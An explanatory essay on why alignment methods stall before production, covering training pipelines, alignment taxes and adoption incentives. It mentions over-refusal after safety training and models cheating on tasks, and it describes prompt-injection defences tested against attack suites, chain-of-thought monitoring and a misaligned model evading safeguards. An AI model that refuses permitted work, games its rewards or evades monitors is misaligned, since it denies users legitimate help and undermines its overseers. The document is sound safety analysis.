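# Engineering Integration Cost as a Barrier to Adopting Alignment Techniques

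## From a published method to a production model

An alignment method is a technique meant to make an AI model behave as its developer intends, or to detect when it does not. Developers can apply one during training or while the model is in use. Researchers publish many alignment methods, but outsiders know of only a few that run in production models, meaning models that companies have released to users. The usual explanation is that a method reduces a model's capability too much or needs too much computing power. Integration cost, which is the work and delay of building a method into existing systems, evaluating it there and maintaining it, gets less attention.

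A method that barely changes benchmark scores in a paper can seem to have almost no drawbacks and still never reach a released model. The paper typically describes a before-and-after comparison on one or two models, using code the researchers wrote for the experiment. A production model, however, comes out of a training pipeline, the sequence of software, data and compute jobs that turns raw data into a released model, and other people are changing other parts of that pipeline at the same time.

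### The pipeline, stage by stage

Most developers keep their pipelines private, but two reports from November 2026 are unusually detailed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour et al., 2026) describes how the company Reflection built Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters that anyone can download. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) covers six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI give some information about who does this work at larger companies. The details will differ at those companies, but the order of the stages is probably much the same.

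Pretraining comes first. The developer trains a fresh network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Beam took in 23.8 trillion tokens in just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia chips. An alignment method at this stage would change the text, for instance by filtering out dangerous material, or change what the network learns to predict. Reflection requires a trial of every such change on what it calls a scaling ladder. Engineers train a series of models with the change, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters (those that do work on any given token), and compare them with a baseline series. They fit a curve to the baseline,

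L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is training compute, L is the prediction error on held-out text, and a, b and c are constants. From the curve they read off how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the error that the new recipe achieved. Dividing that figure by the compute they actually spent gives the compute efficiency of the change. A value of 1.10 means that the old recipe would have needed 10% more compute; Reflection treats differences under 5% as noise.

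Reflection accepts a change if it reliably raises compute efficiency across model sizes without harming training stability or later evaluations. Alignment methods can be hard to justify by this test. For example, there is no particular reason to expect that removing dangerous text from the training data will help a model predict the rest. Reflection did filter harmful content out of Beam's pretraining data, so the test is not absolute, but anyone proposing such a filter has to argue for it on grounds other than compute efficiency.

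That person may also have to persuade another team. According to Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)*, the ML Performance and Scaling team owns the production pretraining pipeline and works alongside separate Tokens, Architectures and Systems teams. Its engineers are on call during launches, sometimes on evenings and weekends. A researcher with a new pretraining objective is asking for time from engineers whose first duty is to keep the training run going.

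Midtraining continues the same kind of prediction on a smaller, more selective body of text, and usually teaches the model to handle much longer inputs. Data for a new method has to replace other data at this stage. When Reflection extended Beam's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), long documents improved scores on long inputs and lowered scores elsewhere by varying amounts. After a grid search, the team settled on 50% natural long documents, 15% synthetic long-context material and 35% repeats from earlier stages. Adding an alignment dataset to that mixture would require a new search. The K2 Team adds records of the model acting as an agent, already in chat format, as soon as context extension begins. A method designed on the assumption that chat behaviour starts later would therefore be applied after some of that behaviour had formed. On ownership, Anthropic's advertisement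 gives long-context support as an example of work for the pretraining engineers.

Everything after this is post-training, in which the model learns to follow instructions, reason and behave as intended. Reflection split post-training into two branches that started from the same midtrained model. The "agentic" branch covered coding, mathematics and other long tasks, and the "alignment" branch covered safety, accuracy, instruction-following and helpfulness. Each branch went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

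Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations of good answers, is the easiest place to add a method because the researcher can supply a dataset without changing the training software. Safety demonstrations made up only 1.62% of the examples in Beam's alignment branch. But a dataset does not always carry over from one model to the next. To train Beam to say when it lacks the knowledge to answer, Reflection's engineers put each question to an earlier version of Beam 16 times, at six levels of reasoning effort, and used the results to pick which questions it should answer and which it should decline. The next model will have different gaps in its knowledge, so someone will have to rebuild the dataset.

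Reinforcement learning can also undo what the demonstrations taught. Reflection models this with an equation from population genetics:

dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here L is the log-odds that the model shows some behaviour, π is the share of its answers that show it, κη is a constant of the training recipe, and g is how many standard deviations higher those answers score than the alternatives. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays near its level after fine-tuning if g is close to zero. A companion equation for rewards, with its constant fitted on a single run, predicted the gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. If these equations are roughly right, a researcher who adds a behaviour by demonstration also needs to know how later rewards will affect it.

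Those rewards come from RL environments, each a task with a scoring rule. Reflection started from several million tasks for the agentic branch and kept nearly a million. The model's median attempt took about 12 minutes, but roughly 2% of attempts took more than an hour, and about one training step in five included an attempt of more than six hours. To avoid waiting for the long attempts, the system generates attempts on one group of chips and updates the model on another, so the model's weights can change while an attempt is still running. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on speeding up such systems, describes this asynchronous design as increasingly common in industry. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another asynchronous system, which also filters out attempts that failed because a container crashed or a file system broke.

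In a small-scale test, a researcher can let one version of the model finish all its answers before updating it. In Beam's run, the tokens that reached the trainer came from a version that was on average five updates old, and a single attempt could span several versions. A method that compares the model with its own earlier outputs would have to account for this. A new method would also have to fit the scoring rules. Reflection uses a judge model to catch solutions that cheat, and it monitors the model's written reasoning for cheating but does not train against what it finds. A method that rewarded or punished the reasoning text would conflict with that decision.

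Companies divide the work at this stage differently. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training* describes a team that takes base models through all of post-training to produce the released Claude models. Other teams supply the environments, reward signals and verifiers. According to Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), they partner with an "applied production training team" to get research into deployed models. Anthropic also hires engineers to make its reinforcement-learning systems faster, more reliable and easier to use. At OpenAI, the Agent Post-Training team both builds the data, environments and graders and carries the results through major training runs into products, which should mean fewer handovers. Job advertisements show only how a company describes itself to applicants, but Anthropic's do show that moving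 research into production is a separate job.

Developers who train separate branches then have to combine them. The K2 Team merged the weights of five expert models, which took a few minutes. Reflection trained a new "student" model to match the alignment branch's predictions on all the safety and conversation tasks and the agentic branch's predictions on all the coding tasks. The student recovered most of both branches' performance. But in tests that mixed these tasks, it sometimes failed to respond to small changes to a prompt, such as a different output format, and needed stronger cues before it showed the alignment branch's behaviour. An alignment method that works in its own branch may therefore have only a weak effect on coding tasks, which are a large part of what people use these models for.

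Evaluation continues throughout development and intensifies before release. Reflection commissioned Handshake and Mercor to do 1,500 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Two more firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, ran separate tests, and Reflection's staff made more than 2,000 further attack attempts. Reflection used failures from early rounds in later training. A method that changes the model late in this process puts earlier results in doubt, and repeating the tests would involve several organisations.

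The last step is serving, which means running the finished model for users. Reflection published Beam in three numerical formats, two of them compressed, along with a small model that predicts upcoming tokens to speed up output. Engineers would need to check an activation probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations to flag a property of the text) in each format, because compression slightly changes the activations. Anyone can host Beam, so Reflection could not require hosts to run the probe. A company that serves its own model could require it, but its serving engineers would have to do the integration work.

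### Taxes and competitiveness

Writers on AI safety often call all these costs the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the term broadly, as the developer time, extra compute and lost performance measured against an unaligned alternative. It also reports Paul Christiano's distinction between two ways to deal with the tax, finding actors willing to accept it and doing research that lowers it. The narrow sense, which applies here, covers only the capability lost, or the extra compute needed at each use, because a developer applies a method. "Performance tax" is the clearer name for this narrow sense.

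That name comes from Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI when he wrote *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. There is a performance tax on a capability if the aligned model scores lower on it than the unaligned model, which scores Z. Leike prefers to measure the gap in compute. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to reach Z, the tax is T%. Always generating two answers and keeping the better one is a 100% tax. (Leike gives the tax for generating four answers on a tenth of tasks as 40%, but counting only the extra answers, as in the first example, gives 30%.) The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes improves benchmark scores.

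Leike's development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and pay for human feedback. His time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time from a pretrained model to a sufficiently aligned one. It adds up because the steps run in sequence: collecting prompts and demonstrations, fine-tuning, collecting comparisons between answers, training a reward model on them, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. Each step usually needs some debugging. Leike argues that all three taxes discourage adoption, most of all in a competitive market.

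Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had drawn a similar distinction for finished systems. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as its rivals or not much later. Which kind matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first project past some threshold gains a decisive lead. In that world, a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it takes 100 days longer to build.

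Integration cost spans categories in both schemes. It includes much of Leike's development tax, though not the research that invented the method, plus the delay that the engineering causes. In Kokotajlo's terms, it makes a system more expensive and slower to build without changing its performance. A paper can therefore correctly report that a method has zero performance tax even when its integration cost is large.

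### What integration cost consists of

Integration cost can be split into four parts, and Beam supplies an example of each. The first is compatibility with existing infrastructure, meaning whether a method can run on the software already in place. When Reflection trained the student to match its two branches, it reused its reinforcement-learning system for generating attempts and updating weights, and added a step to collect the teachers' predictions and a new training objective. The predictions cover a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens at every position in the text. To reduce traffic between machines, the system instead sends the 5,120 internal values from which a teacher computes its predictions, about a thirtieth as many numbers, and the trainer reconstructs the predictions from them. These additions took real engineering, but they built on a working system. A method that needed its own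 way of generating attempts would have taken far more work.

Added pipeline complexity refers to the problems a new component causes elsewhere in the pipeline. Reflection trained the alignment branch on tasks that required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. Engineers added two graders to the helpfulness reward, one to penalise unnecessary content and the other to penalise withheld content, and weighted each penalty by how well its grader agreed with human labels. The questions became rarer, but the pipeline now had two more graders that could fail.

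The evaluation burden is the work of showing that a method does its job in production and harms nothing else. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Reflection responded by adding a policy of a few sentences to the standing instructions that Beam receives when it runs as an agent, telling it to treat such material as data. To test the policy, the team ran two suites of attacks on 11 models with the policy on and off, for a total of more than 33,000 episodes, and then repeated its broader capability tests. Beam's rate of successful attacks fell from 3.1% to 0.3% on one suite and from 3.6% to zero on the other, with no loss on the capability tests. Because the attacks were fixed, these results don't show how well the policy works against attackers who adapt.

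The maintenance burden is the work that recurs with each new model, dataset or environment. Reflection's reward for good conversation depends on a judge model calibrated to human ratings. The team collected new ratings every two weeks, on 200 to 300 prompts with five annotators for each pair of answers, because the annotators' priorities changed as the model improved. With early, weak versions, they cared most about whether an answer covered the request. Later they gave more weight to focus. Without new ratings, the judge would have kept rewarding qualities that people had come to value less.

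### Stalls, and three explanations for them

A method has stalled when researchers have published it with promising results but no developer is known to use it in production. This definition depends on what outsiders know, which is often little. *K2-Horizon* notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely release the data and decisions behind them, and companies that keep their weights private have even less reason to publish a recipe. An advertisement for Anthropic's post-training team names two well-known methods, Constitutional AI (training against written principles) and RLHF (training on human preferences), but refers to the rest only as "other alignment methodologies".

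Even a published safety report can leave open whether a developer uses a particular method. In November 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a post titled "We don't understand whether GDM intentionally trains on CoT". GDM is Google DeepMind, and CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The post started from what looked like a passing mention in the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 models. If specialists cannot tell whether a leading developer does something deliberately, they can hardly be sure that it does not use a given method. A developer may also have adopted a variant under another name, or tried the method and dropped it without saying so. For most methods that seem to have stalled, outsiders can therefore claim only that they have seen no sign of use.

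There are three rival explanations for why some methods seem to have stalled. The first is that inconvenience keeps developers from adopting methods whose other drawbacks they would accept. *How do we know the AMA answers are coming from real Redwood staff*, a public question-and-answer thread, gives a simple model that fits this explanation, in which developers use reliable alignment techniques when the pressure to do so exceeds the inconvenience. The second explanation is that adoption depends on capability loss and running cost, and that a developer will find the engineers for any method that leaves its product as good and as cheap as before. The third is that the evidence for most methods is too weak to persuade a developer, and the pressure from leadership, staff, customers or the law is too weak to make it try them anyway.

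## The case that inconvenience stops affordable methods

In October 2021 Redwood Research took questions on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One reader described an imaginary 2035 in which Redwood had built tools that made the most advanced models far safer at almost no cost in performance, yet too few of the richest companies used them. What had happened? Buck (2021), in *We're Redwood Research, we do applied alignment research, AMA*, replied with a simple model. (Buck is Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer at the time.) A company uses sufficiently reliable alignment methods if the pressure on it to do so is greater than the inconvenience of using them:

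P > I,

where P is pressure and I is inconvenience.

Pressure can come from a company's leaders, employees, investors, regulators or customers, groups that already get companies to spend money on animal welfare, the environment and diversity. Inconvenience is very close to integration cost. It covers whatever makes a method unattractive even if the method is competitive, meaning that the resulting system performs as well as its rivals and costs no more to train. The model applies only to methods that are "sufficiently reliable", so it doesn't address whether a developer has good reason to believe that a method works.

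### Four kinds of inconvenience

A method may need different algorithms or tools from the ones a company already uses. Buck's deliberately silly example is an aligned system whose training code has to be in Haskell, a programming language much less prone to bugs than Python. Machine learning is not fundamentally harder in Haskell, but all the existing libraries are in Python, so a company would be extremely reluctant to switch. Even if the Haskell version had no performance tax, the company would still have to rewrite a lot of software.

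A method may also need a more complicated process. As a small example, Reflection added two graders to reduce Beam's needless follow-up questions. Elsewhere in the session, Buck mentions a larger example, imitative generalization, which is a complicated proposal for training models on questions that people cannot easily answer themselves. He expected that it would be hard to persuade companies to get it working, and he thought an outside group could do a lot of good by working out the practical details first.

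Some methods require work that AI companies are bad at. Buck expected leading AI companies to be good at machine-learning research, running enormous training jobs, raising money and selling products, and perhaps at dealing with regulators. He had the impression that researchers found human labellers (people who write or rate answers for training) annoying, and so underused methods that involve them. That example is now dated, because Reflection collected fresh human ratings every two weeks while it trained Beam, which suggests that at least one developer treats such work as routine. Companies can learn unfamiliar work or pay others to do it if they have enough reason to.

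Finally, a method may depend on capable, independent red teams that the company takes seriously. Hiring a red team is fairly easy, as Reflection's contracts with outside firms show. It is much harder to give the team's findings enough weight to delay a launch, because a delay affects people who had no part in commissioning the tests. Better software would not remove this inconvenience.

### Three ways for a good method to go unused

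Buck imagines three ways a company might neglect a good method, depending on how inconvenient the method was. Perhaps "they just didn't care", and faced so little pressure that they didn't use even an easy method. This would surprise him, because he thinks people worried about AI could persuade nearly any existing company to do fairly easy things. Perhaps the company cared somewhat, but the method was too inconvenient. Or perhaps the method was not competitive, so even strong pressure might not have been enough.

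Only the case in which a company cared but found the method too inconvenient fits the view that inconvenience stops affordable methods. Redwood set out to prevent this failure. Buck wrote that its applied research aimed to make alignment methods easier to use, rather than to put more pressure on companies to use them. Redwood would try methods on a small scale, so that a company could see that someone had dealt with the practical problems and could get help from people who had implemented the method. If theorists announced a full set of solutions next week, he would want applied researchers to try them on the most capable systems available, and to do so again every year until companies needed them.

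He also guessed that maybe 30% of the risk from AI accidents comes from situations in which researchers more or less solve alignment in time but the relevant companies don't use the solutions. That is a large share, but it covers indifference and uncompetitive methods as well as inconvenience, and he gave no calculation behind it. The inequality doesn't isolate inconvenience as the cause either. Nobody has measured P or I, and an unused method shows only that P was smaller than I, which could be because the pressure was weak or because the inconvenience was great.

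### How many methods a pipeline can carry

The model covers one method at a time, but developers can choose from many. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues for combining methods in agents, which are systems that use a language model to make plans and carry them out. Before acting on a plan, the agent would prompt a fresh copy of the language model to criticise it, including any harm it might do. The post proposes adding this review to written alignment goals, outside review of the agent's reasoning, prompts that evoke a benevolent character, and fine-tuning. It argues that each layer is imperfect but that the package has a low alignment tax, which makes voluntary adoption more likely.

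In the discussion below the post, the author went further and predicted that the big companies would adopt any more reliable method with a low tax. A commenter disagreed, arguing that ideas for aligning language models are easy to come up with and that the question is whether a production pipeline should include five of them or fifty. Each one, the commenter said, needs people to support it in production, possibly a whole team, which is an integration cost. Each also adds computing cost and delay for users, which are performance tax. The commenter also suspected that staff inside the companies already compete to apply their own ideas to production models. An outsider's idea would need insiders to use up some of their influence to promote it.

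If support teams were the only cost, twenty methods would take twice as much work as ten. But methods can also interfere with one another. Among n methods there are

n(n − 1)/2

possible pairs, which comes to 45 for ten methods and 190 for twenty. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each method takes 20 engineer-weeks to build and each pair takes two to check. Ten methods then need 290 engineer-weeks and twenty need 780, so doubling the number of methods multiplies the work by about 2.7. Groups of three or more could interact as well.

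Some experimental evidence suggests that methods can interfere with each other when combined. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) covers three ways of modifying a finished model: editing its knowledge, unlearning (removing knowledge) and compression. Compression made the other interventions less effective, unlearning was especially hard on compressed models, and the order of the interventions substantially changed the results. If order matters, ten methods have 90 ordered pairs instead of 45. Only unlearning is clearly a candidate alignment method. But developers often compress a model before serving it, as Reflection did with Beam, so a method that works on the original may do worse in the version people use.

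The number of pairs is an upper limit, since many methods will not affect each other. Engineers could also assemble the model and run the whole set of evaluations on it instead of testing every pair. Most of the work comes when a score drops and they have to find out why. Removing ten methods one at a time takes ten more versions of the model, and if the cause is a combination of two, there are 45 pairs to consider. For training methods, each version may require another training run.

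Alignment methods also have to work with everything else in the model, and this may matter more than how well they work with each other. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI, described the problem in an interview recorded in December 2025 with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Google has to produce a single set of weights for Gemini, its main language model, and run it on a single serving system. That model has to follow instructions, behave safely, respond quickly, speak many languages and meet perhaps a hundred such requirements in all. A change meant to improve one, such as safety, has unexpected effects on others.

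If Shah's rough figure is right, the first alignment method already has about 100 requirements that it could disturb. The tenth has the same 100 plus nine earlier methods, or 109, only 9% more. On these numbers, the growth in pairs is a minor problem until a developer has dozens of alignment methods. The main problem is that every method, including the first, takes a lot of work to add. This still supports a low limit on how many methods a pipeline can carry, but for a simpler reason than the 45 possible pairs among ten methods.

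An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog is more hopeful about using many methods. It compares safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes many largely independent lines of defence that would catch early signs of a misaligned model. If the defences are independent, there is almost no need to check them in pairs. Independence is more plausible for monitors that watch a model from outside than for training methods that all change the same weights. Shah makes a similar distinction. Filters outside the model cannot solve everything, but he told Wiblin that they are much easier to update than the weights, and that Google mostly relies on tools that leave the weights alone when a safety problem appears after release.

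### What developers' staff say about ease

Google DeepMind's researchers say that ease of implementation guides their choice of safety methods. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They therefore want safety measures that the company could put in place quickly, and they focus mainly on those "that can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline". They acknowledge that these measures tend to be ad hoc and have rough edges, and that some other approaches might give more general theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time. The team can therefore give an approach lower priority because it fits the pipeline badly, even if it would barely reduce a model's performance.

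Shah told Wiblin in an interview that Google DeepMind could do many things to improve safety, but only a few at a time because each takes so long. He said his team knows what to do, and the harder part is implementing it without damaging anything else. Over the previous year or two, the team had come to need more people who would get obvious measures into the product, which meant more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. He advised outsiders to treat AI companies as apathetic, even though he believes they do care, and to tell a company exactly what to do and why it will not harm the other requirements.

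Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team now focuses more on "landing things in production". Activation probes are one example. Neel Nanda, who leads the team's interpretability work, had told 80,000 Hours that probes were a "really simple, really boring technique" that worked. But Shah and Farquhar call them "quite a complex change in production", because they touch many parts of Google's infrastructure. A method that is simple as research can still be hard to integrate, so a paper's description of its method is a poor guide to I.

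Anthropic's staff say less about engineering in particular. Holden Karnofsky, who works there, argued in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that a leading company can reduce risk by developing practical, low-burden safety measures that others might adopt. According to Wiblin's summary of the conversation, Karnofsky thinks a company can get very large safety benefits for a very small "tax". This fits the view that a low burden leads companies to adopt a method, but "tax" could mean lost performance just as easily as engineering work.

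These statements are good evidence that inconvenience delays safety work and affects which methods a developer tries, but weaker evidence that it stops affordable methods, because none of the speakers names a method that a company rejected for being too much trouble. Most of them also work on the same team. Shah stressed to 80,000 Hours that his opinions were his own and not Google's, which probably makes him more candid, but as the head of a safety team he may still find it easier to blame difficult engineering than his employer's priorities.

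### Whether inconvenience gives way to priority

One objection is that developers put up with a lot of inconvenience when they want something. Asynchronous reinforcement learning, for example, complicates training, but developers built such systems anyway to keep expensive chips from sitting idle. If a company will rebuild its training software for speed but rejects a safety method as too inconvenient, it may just not consider safety important enough.

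The history of Google DeepMind's safety team gives some support to this objection. According to Shah and Farquhar, the team used to avoid current priorities for Gemini, partly because they took so much effort and partly because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, having decided that progress on current models had a good chance of carrying over to future systems that could speed up AI research. Shah and Farquhar don't suggest that the work had become easier, only that the team had come to expect more from it. Probes also reached production despite their complexity. Shah and Farquhar credit the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on severe risks, with getting work on such measures started well before the company needed them. In both cases, integration remained difficult, but the reasons to do it grew stronger.

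The reply is that capability work pays for its own rebuilding. Suppose that a new training recipe has a compute efficiency of 1.10 on Reflection's measure. On a run the size of Beam's pretraining, the old recipe would need roughly 600 more chips for the same period to reach the same result. An engineering manager can compare that saving directly with the engineers' time, and the saving may come again with the next model. A safety method with no performance tax saves no chips. Its benefit may be a lower chance of a rare disaster, much of which would fall on people outside the company. To include this difference, the model needs another term:

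P + G > I,

where G is what the change earns for the company in performance, speed or revenue. A capability change can pass this test with no outside pressure at all, whereas a safety method with G near zero has to rely on P. The same amount of inconvenience can therefore stop the safety method and not the capability change, even at a company that sincerely wants both.

The reply works, but it narrows the claim. Inconvenience stops a method only if the method earns the company little and the pressure to adopt it is modest. That is probably true of many alignment methods, and easier integration could determine whether companies adopt them. For example, if the pressure is 6 on some scale and the inconvenience is 10, a researcher who cuts the inconvenience to 5 gets the method adopted without changing anyone's motives.

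Researchers can also look for methods with a positive G, as *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* does. A company would want a fresh copy of the model to check whether an agent's plan will succeed, because that makes the agent more useful, and the same system could also check the plan for harm. This arrangement might not last, though, because the author concedes that developers would have a motive to avoid a review that uses too many resources or rejects too many plans.

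Some of the inconvenience is hard to remove even when a company makes the work a priority. It can hire more engineers to prepare more changes, but all the changes to a model still have to go into one set of weights, and someone has to decide which go first. Some of the changes chosen will turn out to be bad ideas. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years before their interview, people liked the idea of adding more text about alignment research to pretraining data, so that models could help with that research. By late 2025 opinion had shifted towards filtering such text out, partly because a misaligned model could use it to evade its developer's safeguards. Shah used this example to argue against binding commitments, but it also gives a busy pipeline team a defensible reason to wait.

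## The case that capability loss and running cost decide

The view that capability loss and running cost decide adoption starts from the observation that a pipeline team with a hundred requirements to balance may be slow to take on a safety method, but usually finds room for a change that makes the product sell. In the inequality P + G > I, this view treats inconvenience (I) as small next to what a change earns or loses the company (G). A rich company can hire more engineers, but it can't easily sell a model that is worse or more expensive than its rivals'. A performance tax makes G negative, so only strong pressure (P) can get the method adopted, whereas slight pressure should be enough if G is zero or positive.

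### Customers who can leave

Jan Leike makes the market argument for this view in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. If several companies have equally capable pretrained models, and one makes its model better aligned but worse at some task, customers who care about that task have a reason to move to a competitor. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. He thought this pressure was especially strong for models sold through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model), because customers can easily switch between them.

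Leike's example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures, and more people adopted them. Leike cautions that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. For instance, anyone could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computer, which probably attracted many users regardless of its safety measures.

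Leike thinks that development costs and delay also discourage adoption. The stronger view is right only if they matter much less, and the best available reason to think so is that a performance tax grows with use.

### Lost performance as extra compute

Leike's examples of lost performance priced as extra compute follow a simple formula. If a system generates n answers and keeps the best one on a share s of tasks, the tax is

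T = s(n − 1),

because the developer would have paid for one answer anyway. This gives the 100% and 30% taxes mentioned earlier. Leike's own 40% for the second case would be right if the system threw away its first answer and then generated four new ones.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also uses compute to measure what a safety property requires. A smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it needs extra inference compute, which the paper calls a "monitorability tax".

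A developer pays such a tax on every query. Let F be the cost of building a method into the pipeline, m the cost of maintaining it for each new model, k the number of models, c the cost of answering a query and Q the number of queries. The total cost is

F + mk + TcQ.

If usage doubles, the last term doubles and the other two stay the same. Suppose, for illustration, that building the method costs as much as answering a billion queries, and that the tax is 10%. The total tax exceeds the building cost after 10 billion queries, which a service that answers 100 million queries a day reaches in 100 days.

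One-time costs can also shrink relative to the cost of developing the underlying model. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger. The process took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, the company could reuse enough code and data to produce a pretty good model within three months. He warned that the saving might not last, because more capable models would eventually need different alignment methods.

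The market argument is weaker where there are no customers to lose, as in Leike's example of AI systems that do alignment research. If the research needed for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development budget, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax might be acceptable for such work.

### How customers respond to price and quality

Data on API use suggest that a company that passed a 10% tax on to customers would lose a noticeable amount of business but keep most of it. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied usage on Microsoft Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. They estimated that the price elasticity for a given model from a given provider is just above one, so a 10% price rise reduces usage by slightly more than 10%. The higher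 price would make up most of the lost revenue.

This estimate doesn't settle the matter, because it comes from day-to-day price differences between companies that host the same model, whereas Leike was writing about competing models over the long run. But other findings also suggest that many customers tolerate high prices. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, yet closed models kept roughly 60–75% of OpenRouter's usage for most of the period. Benchmarks may miss real differences in quality, and customers may also pay for privacy, support or a familiar brand. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage, describes demand as inelastic overall, although demand from hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines is very sensitive to cost.

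Switching may also be harder than Leike assumed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists conversation history, personalisation, and the credentials and access policies for connected tools among the things customers cannot easily take with them. However, it concludes that a large enough difference in price and performance can overcome these obstacles.

Customers seem to respond more to quality. According to Demirer and colleagues, the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of usage, and none of them had existed in February. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. Some of this turnover was within one company, as new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly replaced older ones. Not every customer wants the most capable model. People used models close to the frontier for programming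 but much weaker ones for translation and role-play.

For a leading company, a loss of coding ability is probably more dangerous than a 10% rise in running costs. Leike's conversion between the two holds only if extra compute recovers the lost ability and customers don't mind paying for it. The evidence supports the claim about capability loss better than the claim that a 10% tax is prohibitive.

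### Methods that improve the product

Some alignment methods have a negative tax, because they make a model more useful. *The case for a negative alignment tax* gives RLHF (training on human preferences) as the main example, and argues that the leading companies adopted it because they needed it to compete, and probably not out of concern about catastrophic risks. Leike reports that in OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an RLHF-trained InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3 received examples of the task. RLHF also took a lot of integration work, including a new codebase and the management of human labellers, but developers did that work because it improved the product.

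*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025), by staff at the company AE Studio, compares alignment to solar power, which spread as it became cheaper than fossil fuels. The essay lists ten papers in which an alignment technique seems to improve performance (a negative alignment tax). Some are weak examples. One averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, which reduces a positive tax but doesn't make it negative. Another has a model repeatedly recombine and refine its own answers, which looks much more like ordinary capability research. The authors acknowledge that not every alignment technique has a negative tax.

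A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* doubted that RLHF as a whole should count as an example of one. If a developer told raters to reward only helpfulness, the model would probably be no less capable, and users who dislike refusals might prefer it. The authors replied that RLHF accounts for much of the difference in behaviour between GPT-4 and its base model, and that this difference goes far beyond refusals. Both points can be true. Companies adopted RLHF because it made models helpful, and they could use the same system to make models harmless at little extra development cost. But customers pay for the helpfulness, so a company has no commercial reason to keep the harmlessness training if it drives them away.

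This is a problem for methods that only reduce rare or future harms. Suppose a method prevents a failure that occurs once in a million queries. A customer who sends 1,000 queries a month would see that failure about once every 83 years, so they wouldn't notice the improvement. A developer that answers 100 million queries a day would see it 100 times a day and might well want to prevent it, but because of pressures such as its reputation, the law or its own policy. If the harm would come only from more capable future models, even the developer sees no failures today. Such a method has no negative tax to help it spread, and any positive tax gives developers a commercial reason not to adopt it.

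### What safety training costs now

Earlier measurements gave mixed results. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews them and notes that RLHF made InstructGPT worse on some language benchmarks until OpenAI mixed pretraining data back in. Anthropic found in 2022 that RLHF reduced the capability of models below about 10 billion parameters but improved models with 13 and 52 billion. Newer studies deal with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

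In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 safety examples for five epochs (passes through the data). They compared two datasets. The examples in SafeChain contain long, varied reasoning that leads to a refusal, while those in DirectRefusal all contain the same short thought, that the model should not answer. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that it answered harmfully.

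| s1.1-32B | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model safest, but it cost more accuracy than the model had gained from its reasoning training in the first place. Leike's conversion gives a rough idea of how large these taxes are. Suppose a checker could spot every wrong answer, and each new attempt succeeded at the model's average rate. If Z is the accuracy before safety training and Z′ the accuracy after it, the tax would be

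T = Z/Z′ − 1,

or 13% for SafeChain and 95% for DirectRefusal. The true figures would be higher, because checkers make mistakes and a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard questions.

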